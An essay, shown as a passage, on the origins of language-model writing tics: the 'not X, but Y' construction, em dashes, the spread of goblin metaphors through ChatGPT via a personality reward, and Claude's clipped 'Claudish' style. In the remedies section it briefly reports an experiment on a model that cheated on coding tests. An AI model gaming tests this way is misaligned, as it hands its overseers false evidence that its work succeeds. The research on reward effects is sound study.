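The other explanation is that raters favor the pattern. Boggia thinks they reward answers that sound confident and incisive, as upward corrections do. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist who studies AI writing, told Oremus it was plausible that reviewers gave such answers high marks. Oremus suggests that the pattern gives an impression of nuance, as if the model were reasoning its way from a poor description to a better one. Neither Boggia nor Oremus has ratings data to support this. Boggia extends the argument from research on single words like "delve" and calls the attribution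 an inference, since the measurements include no base model.

If raters liked the pattern in general, models should also use it more than people do in every genre, but the Claude models in Boggia's sample used it less than people did in informal questions and answers. Raters might like it only in some genres, or the training prompts might contain few requests for casual writing. These genre differences are themselves uncertain. Two people labelled the same passages for genuine corrections to check an Italian version of the counting program, and they reached only fair agreement.

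The evidence about automatic judges is more direct. Peng and colleagues found that reward models gave higher scores to "not X, but Y" than to the reordered "Y, not X". They also compared each original answer with a version that stated only Y, using pairs that a separate model had rated equal in quality. All five reward models favored the original, scoring it higher in 53% to 69% of comparisons, excluding ties. Part of that advantage may come from the content in X.

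Peng and colleagues also asked two language models to compare the versions, on a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a strong preference for the original. When nothing in the context had raised X, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.63 and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.52. Each model's average was almost the same when the correction was useful.

In one example, a commentary on the footballer Lionel Messi's World Cup title said it mattered not because he had finally won, but because of the redemption he had earned over more than twenty years. Nobody had suggested the first reason. A model judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically", but still preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately". A model trained on such judgments would learn to use the "not because X, but because Y" pattern even when there was nothing to correct.

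The preference data from actual training projects show no clear link between the pattern and which answer was chosen, once other differences between the answers are taken into account. The pattern is rare in these data, though more common among chosen answers than rejected ones. In the data for Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant, it appears in 86 chosen answers and 75 rejected ones, out of 271,958 pairs. For OLMo 2, the counts are 253 and 200 out of 376,910. Longer answers have more room for any pattern, so Peng and colleagues adjusted for length and for the proportion of Chinese text. The adjusted odds ratios were 0.95 for Tülu 3 and 1.04 for OLMo 2, where 1 means no difference, and both were well within the range of chance.

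Even so, both models used the pattern more after DPO. They may have learned it indirectly, by becoming more emphatic or by writing in ways that resemble longer answers. Or English counterparts of the pattern in the same data may have affected how the models write Chinese. The search covered only the Mandarin form, so it can't test that last explanation.

A third explanation, which several experts described to Oremus, is that models write one token at a time. After "This is", the words "not just" are a safe continuation that postpones the choice of a description. The model can then use the obvious word as X, which makes a more striking Y easier to reach. Boggia regards this as a minor influence that amplifies a habit from training. That seems right, because base models also write one token at a time, and those that Peng and colleagues tested rarely used the pattern.

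Recent models still often describe things by what they are not, although a one-line instruction can sharply reduce this. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does it 12 times as often as human writers. Claude uses a related pattern, comparisons of the form "less X, more Y", 82 times as often as people do.

### The em dash

Em dashes have become much rarer in OpenAI's newest models, but in early 2026 several widely used assistants still used them often. Freeburg asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics without mentioning punctuation. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and DeepSeek V3 used 7.0. Two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2, ranging from 0.3 to 17.1, so even GPT-4.1 was within the range of individual writers.

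Freeburg traces models' habit of using em dashes to Markdown in the pretraining data. Programmers' documentation and many discussion sites use Markdown, where hyphens begin list items and rows of hyphens separate sections. On this account, a model learns to put a dash wherever one unit of meaning ends and another begins. In ordinary prose it can't use headings or bullet points to do this, but it can use an em dash. Raters who like clear, organised writing then reinforce the habit.

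Other explanations don't involve Markdown. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has proposed that the em dashes come from digitised nineteenth-century books, written when the dashes were most common. Raters may instead reward em dashes simply because they associate them with educated writing. Freeburg accepts that all of these influences could operate together, but argues that only the Markdown explanation accounts for why models keep using the dashes when told to avoid Markdown.

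That argument is weak, because em dashes are not part of Markdown, so an instruction to avoid Markdown doesn't require a model to remove them. Some models removed them anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 9.1 to 0.2 dashes per 1,000 words when Freeburg told it to write flowing prose without Markdown. In a second test, an instruction that mentioned only formatting had the same effect. Dashes and formatting therefore seem to be linked, at least in Claude. But that link could have formed in post-training, if the heavily formatted example answers also contained many dashes.

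In the available comparison with a base model, em dashes were less common after post-training. Freeburg had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B write on the same topics. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the Instruct model used none in 9,241. Freeburg takes the four dashes as evidence of a tendency that existed before post-training. But that rate, 0.5 per 1,000 words, is well below the human average, so it shows only that the base model could use em dashes, not that it was inclined to overuse them. If both versions used them equally often, all four would still appear in the base model's text about one time in twenty.

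In Llama, post-training reduced the dashes or left them about as rare as before. GPT-4.1 and Claude have no public base models to compare. Dash use differs greatly between companies' models, which suggests that post-training matters, since the models presumably learned from similar web text. But the companies also choose and filter that text differently. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to refute, because it can explain frequent dashes as a tendency that post-training amplified and their absence as one that it suppressed. A fairer test would use a model whose pretraining data contained almost no Markdown.

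OpenAI may have chosen deliberately to have ChatGPT use some of its dashes. Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted the frequency of dashes in response to users' preferences. If so, an accidental bias among raters would explain fewer of ChatGPT's dashes.

### Which stage of post-training is responsible?

A comparison between a base model and a finished assistant reflects every change made in between, including supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward attribute the overused words mainly to preference training because, as far as they knew, none of the other differences between the two Llama versions contributes to word overuse. This does not rule out fine-tuning, which their comparison did not test separately. Reinhart and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the companies have not documented the process well enough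 to identify the cause more precisely.

Comparing checkpoints from each training stage can narrow this down. Nik Khah and Bahreini generated short stories with the checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Zephyr. They measured each story's predictability as the average −log p(next token) under a base model from the other family, so a lower number means more predictable prose. The table shows their results alongside those of Peng and colleagues for the Mandarin "not X, but Y".

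| Measure | Model | Change at SFT | Further change at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise per token in short stories | OLMo 2 | −9.2% | +2.2 points |
| Surprise per token in short stories | Zephyr | −24.9% | +0.9 points |
| "Not X, but Y" per 10,000 characters | OLMo 2 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| "Not X, but Y" per 10,000 characters | Tülu 3 | +0.02 | +0.15 |

The stories became more predictable at SFT, before any preference training, so raters' tastes at the DPO stage can't be the reason. The "not X, but Y" pattern increased more at DPO than at SFT. OLMo 2 appears in both comparisons, so two features of one model family's writing can change mainly at different stages. However, its SFT figure in the second comparison is fragile, because leaving out answers that hit the length limit turns the increase into a decrease.

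DPO made the stories no more predictable to the other family's base model, but considerably more predictable to their own family's finished model. For OLMo 2, the finished model's surprisal relative to its own base model fell by a further 0.45 per token between the SFT and DPO stories. SFT may therefore have supplied much of a general assistant style, and DPO may have added more of what distinguishes one family from another, but the evidence is tentative because it comes from only two small families.

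Other studies disagree about which stage narrows a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu, who found that variety survived SFT and fell at DPO. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares the one-word answers of 105 models and finds that they narrow most at SFT. In one version of Olmo 3, the share of answers matching the most common choice across all the models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after SFT, and DPO and reinforcement learning then changed it little. Part of the rise came from the model learning to answer the question at all, which base models often fail to do.

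In the same research, the base model never chose "serendipity" when asked 199 times to pick a word. The word appeared after SFT, although it is rare in the post-training data, then fell to 7% of answers after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Someone who compared only the base and finished models would have seen a small rise from zero and could easily have credited it to preference training, even though the word became less common during that stage.

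## How a reward for one personality spread goblin metaphors through ChatGPT

ChatGPT had a small habit of comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers that had nothing to do with folklore. OpenAI searched its own rewards and training data, which outsiders can't see, and published its findings on April 29, 2026.

### The first signs

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but saw little cause for alarm at the time. The company gave no absolute rates, so these figures don't show how common either word was.

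The habit became obvious with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a forum post that OpenAI links to, a user estimates that the word "goblin" came up in over half of their conversations, and gives examples such as "hiding exclusions like little goblins". OpenAI investigated again and found that the creatures came up especially often for users who had chosen one particular personality.

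### The Nerdy personality

ChatGPT lets users pick a personality, which sets the tone of its answers. The one called Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". All the other responses together, 97.5% of the total, accounted for the remaining 33.3%. Dividing each share of mentions by its share of responses gives

rate in Nerdy / rate elsewhere = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78.

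On average, responses from the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses. Some of that gap may come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than others do.

The system prompt for Nerdy also explains some of the goblin metaphors. OpenAI told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and to treat the world as strange and enjoy its strangeness. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures, and the model used goblins as one way of being playful.

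The prompt can't easily explain why goblin mentions increased between versions. OpenAI published a chart of the change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for each personality. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) gives the figures for Nerdy, Quirky and Cynical, and PC Gamer gives those for Friendly and Default.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | GPT-5.4 as a multiple of GPT-5.2 |
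|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | Little change or a slight fall | About 1 or less |

The Nerdy personality was available with both versions. Something in the newer model's weights must have made it mention goblins about 40 times as often under the same instructions, unless OpenAI rewrote the Nerdy prompt in between or the chart reflects a growing number of Nerdy users.

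### The audit of rewards

OpenAI suspected that the goblin metaphors came from training its models to follow personality instructions. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, the company compared how each reward signal had scored rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and rollouts from the same task that did not.

The reward that OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit. It gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas an unbiased reward would be expected to do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time, and less often with more datasets. The percentage doesn't show how large the advantage was,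 although OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as particularly high. Even a modest advantage could have made these metaphors common if the penalty for departing from the reference model was weak.

The comparison does not show which features of the goblin answers raised their reward. An answer with a goblin in it probably also has more jokes and looser sentences, and a reward for playfulness should score it higher for those reasons. OpenAI could have isolated the word's effect by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in finished answers and scoring them again, but it reported no such test. The distinction matters little for how the habit grew, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of every token in a high-scoring answer, whichever part earned the score. It matters more for fixing the habit, because if the reward favoured whimsical metaphors in general, a model that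 could no longer use goblins might turn to other whimsical nouns. OpenAI later found a family of such words, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether human ratings or a language model's judgments lay behind the Nerdy reward. Before OpenAI published its explanation, the blogger Scott Alexander had guessed that a couple of human raters were very fond of goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their feedback. A reader of *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an essay that collects such guesses, commented that Alexander had turned out to be right. He was right that training had exaggerated a reward, but the part about human raters is still a guess. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, also traces the goblins to human feedback, which is unconfirmed for the same reason.

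### The spread to other personalities

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins began to appear in responses from other personalities too. To find out why, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

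Transfer of this kind is possible because one set of weights produces all the personalities. Suppose that training adds the same amount, δ, to the log-odds of a goblin in every context. Then, in every context,

new odds = old odds × exp(δ).

If goblins start out in 1 of 100 Nerdy answers and 1 of 7,800 others, a fivefold rise in the odds takes them to about 5 of 100 and 5 of 7,800. The same proportional rise adds about four percentage points to the rate in Nerdy answers but only about a twentieth of a point to the rate in others. A change that affected only the Nerdy personality would have left the rate in other answers unchanged.

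The chart of released models doesn't fit this well, though. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions grew about 40-fold in Nerdy but only 1.6-fold in Default. Perhaps the samples that OpenAI tracked came from a single training run, and other training before the release made the personalities diverge. Or the samples without the Nerdy prompt may have had little in common with ordinary conversations. OpenAI doesn't discuss the discrepancy and published no rates from the tracking.

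Goblin mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt could also have risen together because another reward, applied to every personality, began to favour whimsical metaphors at the same time. In that case, the habit would not have needed to transfer from the Nerdy personality to the others. OpenAI's audit is evidence against this, since the company says the Nerdy reward stood out immediately, but it gave no figures for the other rewards. The claim that the Nerdy reward increased goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt is therefore better supported than the claim that it increased them elsewhere.

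### The feedback loop and GPT-5.5

OpenAI also described a slower way for a tic to spread, through its training data. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a particular tic, so the tic becomes more frequent in the model's rollouts. The company then uses some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns to imitate the tic even in situations where the reward for nerdiness never applied. The tic is therefore already more common when the next round of reinforcement learning begins.

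The published shares allow a rough estimate of how strong this effect could be. Suppose OpenAI had pooled rollouts in the same proportions as ChatGPT's traffic, with 2.5% from Nerdy, and fine-tuned a new model on them with the Nerdy prompt removed. Outside Nerdy, the old model mentioned goblins at 0.342 times its overall average rate. A new model that imitated the pool would mention them at the overall average rate, about 2.9 times (1 / 0.342) as often as the old model did outside Nerdy. A single round of fine-tuning could thus nearly triple the rate in ordinary conversations without further reward. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many Nerdy rollouts it reused or whether it kept the prompt attached to them. If it did keep the prompt, the new model could have learned to mention goblins mostly when given that prompt.

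GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality. After OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy from the comparison. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and when OpenAI searched its fine-tuning examples, it found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

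"Many" is hard to interpret without a count or a comparison with how often people use the words. The search also can't separate the effect of those examples from that of the reward. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning still included the Nerdy reward. If it did, the model could have picked up the habit from both. The retired personality's prompt can't be responsible, because GPT-5.5 never had it in ChatGPT.

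Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed the creature metaphors. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model to draw a unicorn out of keyboard characters, the result looked much more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI added a line to the Codex instructions that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and also bans all other animals and creatures unless they are unmistakably relevant. Willison (2026) quoted the line the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

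Some readers wondered whether the instruction itself had put goblins into the model's answers. Arena, a site where people compare models, plotted the use of creature words by successive GPT models and confirmed the pattern that users had reported. It said it had not given the models any instruction against creatures. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can compare the answers.

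### Goblins before GPT-5.1

ChatGPT was already mentioning these creatures a year before GPT-5.1. In *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), the language blogger Ace Linguist searched old chats and found "gremlin" in a November 2024 conversation with GPT-4o. "Goblin" first appeared in March 2025, and both words came up often that spring. OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started before it noticed, and links to a Reddit thread about the names ChatGPT used for people.

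These early cases are compatible with OpenAI's explanation, since a reward can only strengthen goblin metaphors if the model already produces some. But they mean that the Nerdy reward explains why the words became more common, and that the words first came from somewhere else. OpenAI hasn't said when it first trained with the reward. It also hasn't broken down the 175% rise after GPT-5.1 by personality, so the evidence connecting that first rise to Nerdy is indirect.

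The blog Ace Linguist suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that the words came from Tumblr, where users have long called themselves gremlins and "art goblins", and from Reddit, where the usage spread. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly arranged to train on content from both sites, but nobody outside the company knows which model first learned from it. Older computing culture is another possible source. A reader of *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes an early manual for the Unix operating system, in which a gnome deep in the system gathers the characters the user types. A model trained on a lot of such writing and then instructed to be nerdy would have had many examples of these creatures to draw on.

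OpenAI argues that the goblins were not simply an internet trend, because a trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. This argument is weaker than the audit, because uneven use would be expected with or without the reward. A model that learned "goblin" from jokes on Tumblr would use it mostly when someone asked it to be funny. Ace Linguist, who always addresses Codex in an authoritative tone, has never seen it mention a goblin. A user who asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour, and then said they liked its goblins, got more of them every other turn. The 40-fold growth within one personality over two releases is harder to explain as an internet trend.

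A small test in the essay *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* seemed to contradict the reward explanation. The test consisted of about an hour of prompting five GPT models through the API to get them to mention goblins. Asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins in ten answers each. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. The essay treats this as evidence against human feedback as the cause, and tentatively suggests that the cause is a state that coding sometimes brings out in the models.

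But a model that mentioned goblins in up to about one in four answers could plausibly give ten answers without one. Most of the questions also asked for a single word, which leaves no room for a metaphor. Users complained about goblin metaphors in longer, chattier answers, and a model can have that habit without naming goblins as a favourite word.

### An outside experiment

OpenAI has not published an experiment that trains the same model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without, which would settle whether the reward caused the goblin metaphors to spread. A third run, with the reward but without reused rollouts in the fine-tuning data, would show how much the feedback loop contributed.

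In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected 10,000 ordinary requests and had Qwen3-4B answer them as a nerdy mentor who must always mention a goblin. They kept the answers that mentioned one and fine-tuned models on them, using one fixed system prompt for each model. Then they counted mentions of goblins in each model's answers to new requests, both with the system prompt used in training and with others.

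How far the habit spread depended on the prompt used in training. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under the others. For Llama the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%. When they trained with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, with a goblin rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under the other prompts.

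Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays when it has no special instructions. They argue that this persona influences the model under every prompt, so training that changes the persona changes the model's behavior under all of them. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's average internal activity from its average with no system prompt. Across 15 prompts and four habits, habits tended to be more confined when the prompt moved this activity farther, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

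A further experiment suggests how OpenAI's explanation could still be right, even though this result implies that a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy should have contained the goblins. The researchers first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and it then did so in 46.4% of answers under a range of prompts. When they trained it again with one of three other system prompts, the average rate outside that prompt rose to 68.0%. Without the first round of training, the second left that rate at 0.4%. A habit that is already part of the default persona can apparently grow under all prompts, even when later training rewards it under only one. ChatGPT was in roughly that position, because it already mentioned goblins in some ordinary conversations before GPT-5.1 and its own answers were fed back into training.

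The two sets of results may also be closer than they look, because Zhao and colleagues report differences in percentage points and OpenAI reports proportions. In Zhao and colleagues' second round alone, the rate was 63.8% under the training prompt, about 160 times the 0.4% elsewhere. That ratio is larger than the 78-fold one in ChatGPT but of the same general size. If the untrained models almost never mentioned goblins, even 0.4% could be a large proportional rise, which users would notice across hundreds of millions of conversations.

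The experiment differs from OpenAI's situation in important ways: its models are far smaller, every training example contained a goblin, and the researchers taught the habit by imitation, whereas OpenAI's began with a reward. The experiment shows that a habit can spread in the way OpenAI describes and identifies conditions that help it spread, but it can't show that ChatGPT's habit spread that way.

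### Were the remedies superficial?

Retiring the Nerdy personality had the quickest effect. If its users had moved to other personalities and the goblin rates there had stayed the same, ChatGPT's total goblin mentions would have fallen by about 66%. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures and filtered training data that contained the words. GPT-5.5 had already finished most of its training, so the line in the Codex instructions was a stopgap that could not change the model's weights.

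Critics have focused on the stopgap measures. *the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay that compares the case to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, describes the fix as asking the model nicely not to do it. Northeastern Global News calls the retirement of Nerdy a quick fix. Both descriptions are fair to those measures, but they leave out the changes to the reward and the data, which address the causes that OpenAI identified. It was unclear whether those changes had worked when OpenAI published its account, because it had not yet released a model trained entirely with the new reward and the filtered data.

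Filtering by word is also imprecise. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so filtering out every use would have removed ordinary answers about animals. A filter that covers only the known tics misses any creature nobody thought to list. OpenAI doesn't say how its filter distinguishes a stray metaphor from a question about folklore.

Zhao and colleagues tested a different remedy, which lets a developer keep a habit in one personality. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty for any change in the model's answers when it has no system prompt. When the models were trained with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 50.5% to 6.1% for Llama, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. They did not test the penalty on goblins in reinforcement learning. When they used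 it there on a model that cheated on coding tests, the cheating almost disappeared even under the training prompt, so a developer might lose a rewarded style they wanted to keep.

A more serious criticism is that unwanted habits are hard to detect. Riedl points out that companies train a model for months and may learn only afterwards that it has picked up something unwanted, which is roughly what happened with GPT-5.5. *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that OpenAI caught this habit only because it involved a single noun that anyone could search for. Users had been seeing the word "goblin" in answers since early 2025, and OpenAI added it to its check because one researcher happened to have come across it a few times. The audit then depended on sorting rollouts by whether they contained either of two words. OpenAI would need a way to measure sentence rhythm, or how much an answer leaves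 unexplained, before it could audit a reward's effect on either.

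## Claude's clipped style and training on code and mathematics

Claudish, the style of the 2026 Claude models, is mostly a way of building sentences. That makes it harder to count and to trace to a particular reward than ChatGPT's goblin metaphors, which OpenAI could investigate by searching for two words. Users who dislike Claudish say they have to read a reply several times to find out what Claude has done, and they rarely complain about a single word.

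### What Claudish looks like

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) collected conversations with a range of language models. The first four examples below come from its conversations with Claude models, and the last two from users' own conversations with Claude.

| Claude's words | Plain English |
|---|---|
| "calendar it" | Put it in your calendar |
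| "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | I ran each test on the original code and confirmed that it failed there |
| "covered str but forgot its sibling scalar-like type bytes" | Handled text strings but not byte strings, a closely related kind of data |
| "a horror movie soundtrack generator in your skull" | A habit of imagining scary background music |
| "the section where the skimmability goal bites hardest" | The section that people most need to be able to skim |
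| "Tasks wearing a question's clothes" | Tasks phrased as questions |

Claude leaves out words that a person would normally include, and it joins nouns into long labels. In one conversation, Opus 5 used the phrase "verified red" four times. Programmers call a failing test "red", and a new test for a bug should fail on code that still has the bug. "Verified red" means that the new test was run on that code and did fail. A programmer can work this out, but the sentence doesn't explain it to other readers.

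Claude also describes abstract things as if they could act, writing that a check "forgets" something or a goal "bites". People do this in everyday English too, as when they say a law forbids something, but Claude does it more often and with less familiar verbs, so the reader has to guess the literal meaning. A goal that "bites" might be important, hard to meet, or a source of errors.

Claude also uses stock phrases, such as "load-bearing" and "gated on". According to Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, these don't last long. Users notice a phrase, somebody files a bug report about it, and the next model drops it. In July 2025 the phrase was "You're absolutely right!", which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said to a user who had typed only "Yes please". Jadhav contrasts such phrases, which come from the model's training, with the playful verbs that Claude Code displays while the model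 is working. A person wrote those verbs, and a setting can change them.

Users describe the same models as both clipped and wordy. cmart (2026), in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, finds Claude's sentences short and punchy. But Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, reports that users complained within a week of Opus 5's release that it buried answers in explanation. The Closing Window describes Opus 4.7 as terse, while Anthropic called it "quite verbose".

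Both descriptions can be right, because

words in an answer = number of points × words per point.

A clipped answer can be longer than a plain one if it makes more points. A plain answer that makes 8 points at 25 words each is 200 words long, while a clipped answer might make 40 points at 12 words each, or 480 words. Users say Claude writes reports like this after long coding jobs, listing every check and minor discovery and referring to them by labels that it invented along the way and never explained.

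Clark and colleagues ended a coding session early if the model's replies to the user reached about 8,000 tokens in total. Only three of their 45 sessions reached that limit, all with Opus 5. Opus 5 also used more hard-to-read constructions than its successor.

### Kernion's account

On September 23, 2026, the day after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Jackson Kernion, an engineer who works on Claude's fine-tuning, answered a question about why Opus 4.6 had been the last Claude model to write well. Kernion said that for later models, Anthropic had concentrated more on mathematics and code. It had also given them a lot of training in writing technical explanations for other AI models, which Kernion named as the main reason for Claudish. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 summarised the answer in *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026).

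A language model can use far more text at once than a person can hold in memory, and it picks up subtler cues. Kernion argues that a style suited to language models overloads people with information.

A training task might have one model write a note about a half-finished job and a second model complete the job from the note, with a reward that depends on whether the result works. This example is hypothetical, because Anthropic has not described its tasks. The second model can refer back to any earlier line of the session, so an unexplained label from 40 pages ago is as useful to it as a full description, and using the label leaves room for another fact. If notes packed with facts led to more successes, training would make such notes more common. A label that a human reader would have forgotten would not lower the reward, because no person takes part in the scoring.

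Kernion traces the problem to the training rewards, some of which make text easier for models to understand and others easier for people. The more a company trains on mathematics and code, the more it must deliberately reward explanations that people find short and clear. Kernion thinks Anthropic struck a better balance in Opus 5.5, and prefers its writing to that of every model released after Opus 4.6, though not to that of Opus 4.6 itself.

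If Kernion is right, the decline began with Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released about ten weeks after Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives that model's release date as February 5, 2026. Maier lists the releases of Opus 4.7 on April 16, Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22.

On this account, Claudish comes from the weights and is an unintended side effect of the training tasks Anthropic chose. cmart disagrees and considers the voice at least partly deliberate, because GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 4 write more normally. That comparison shows that a company can avoid the style, but not that Anthropic chose it, since different training tasks could have produced the different styles unintentionally.

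cmart also observes that Anthropic's own articles sound nothing like Claude. This fits Kernion's account slightly better, because a company that liked the voice enough to train for it might be expected to write that way itself. But cmart suggests other reasons for the difference. For instance, Anthropic may want to show that people, and not its product, are in charge of what it says.

### Measuring hard-to-read sentences

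Kernion's account depends on the models' writing actually being hard for people to read. Clark and colleagues looked for evidence of this by counting constructions that earlier research has linked to slower or more effortful reading.

| Construction | Example | Why it may slow a reader down |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word combinations | "verified red" | People take longer over words they can't predict |
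| Words far from the words they depend on | A subject separated from its verb by a long aside | The reader has to remember the first word until the second arrives |
| Object relative clause without "that" | "behaviour the old code never reached" | The word order is less common, and no word marks the start of the clause |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
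| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader first takes the word for a noun |
| Inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "this asymmetry bites" | The literal meaning makes no sense, so the reader has to find another |

They measured rare combinations in two ways. One is the number of word pairs per thousand that never occur in a large reference text. The other is perplexity, which measures how hard each word is to predict, on average, from counts of three-word sequences in the reference text.

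The distances between related words needed an adjustment. Words in a short sentence can't be far apart, so a clipped style would look easy to read merely because its sentences are short. Clark and colleagues therefore sorted sentences of up to 30 words into five length bands and dropped longer ones. They then calculated

adjusted distance = sum over the bands of (weight of the band × average distance in that band),

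where the weight is the band's share of all such word links in Wikipedia. The result is the average distance that a model would have if its sentences were as long as Wikipedia's.

The researchers studied nine recent models: four from Anthropic, three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. They added five small open models, including base versions. Each recent model held ten casual conversations, on topics such as learning the guitar at 40, and looked for bugs in real projects in five coding sessions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user. Each of the 14 models also wrote 70 essays on assignments from American schools.

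The two base models had no system prompt and continued the text of each essay assignment. All the others ran in the same open-source software, not in the companies' own products, so the system prompts of the Claude apps can't explain the results. Their instructions differed only in the model's name, except that one small model received a different system prompt by mistake. The researchers analysed only the last thing a model wrote before handing back to the user, not the notes it made while working.

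#### Comparison with human writing

The study used film and television subtitles as the human baseline for the chats, and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, for the coding sessions. In the chats, most of the nine recent models put related words farther apart, stacked more nouns and used more object relative clauses without "that" than people did. But subtitles are a doubtful match for these chats. In a chat about whether to rent or buy a home, Opus 5 recommended "brokerage money market funds", which the study gives as an example of stacked nouns. A human adviser would use the same term, but people in films rarely give that kind of advice.

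All nine models also paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things more often than people did, and used more rare word combinations. The human evidence for both findings comes only from 2,934 highly rated essays by students in grades 6 to 12. The researchers did not count inanimate subjects in the subtitles or on Stack Exchange, and they had already used both sources as reference texts for word combinations. Nobody asked the models to write like students, and an adult professional might also use rarer combinations than a 13-year-old does.

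#### Translation into Japanese and back

Clark and colleagues also compared each model's writing with a paraphrase of it. A translation program turned every sentence into Japanese and then back into English, which keeps the meaning roughly the same but replaces the wording, usually with something more common. If "calendar it" comes back as "put it in your calendar", a more ordinary wording was available. The topic can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both versions.

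The originals contained more rare combinations than the paraphrases for almost all the recent models in all three settings. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relative clauses without "that". The originals generally had fewer of these clauses with "that", which suggests that the models tend to skip the optional word. In chats and coding sessions the originals also had more stacked nouns and longer distances between related words.

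Translation programs also make human prose more ordinary, so some of this change would happen to any text. The small models provide a rough check, because both versions of Llama and the base version of Olmo 3 showed little or no change in their word combinations after translation. Evidently, not every text has many rare combinations for the program to remove. Translating the students' essays into another language and back would be a better control.

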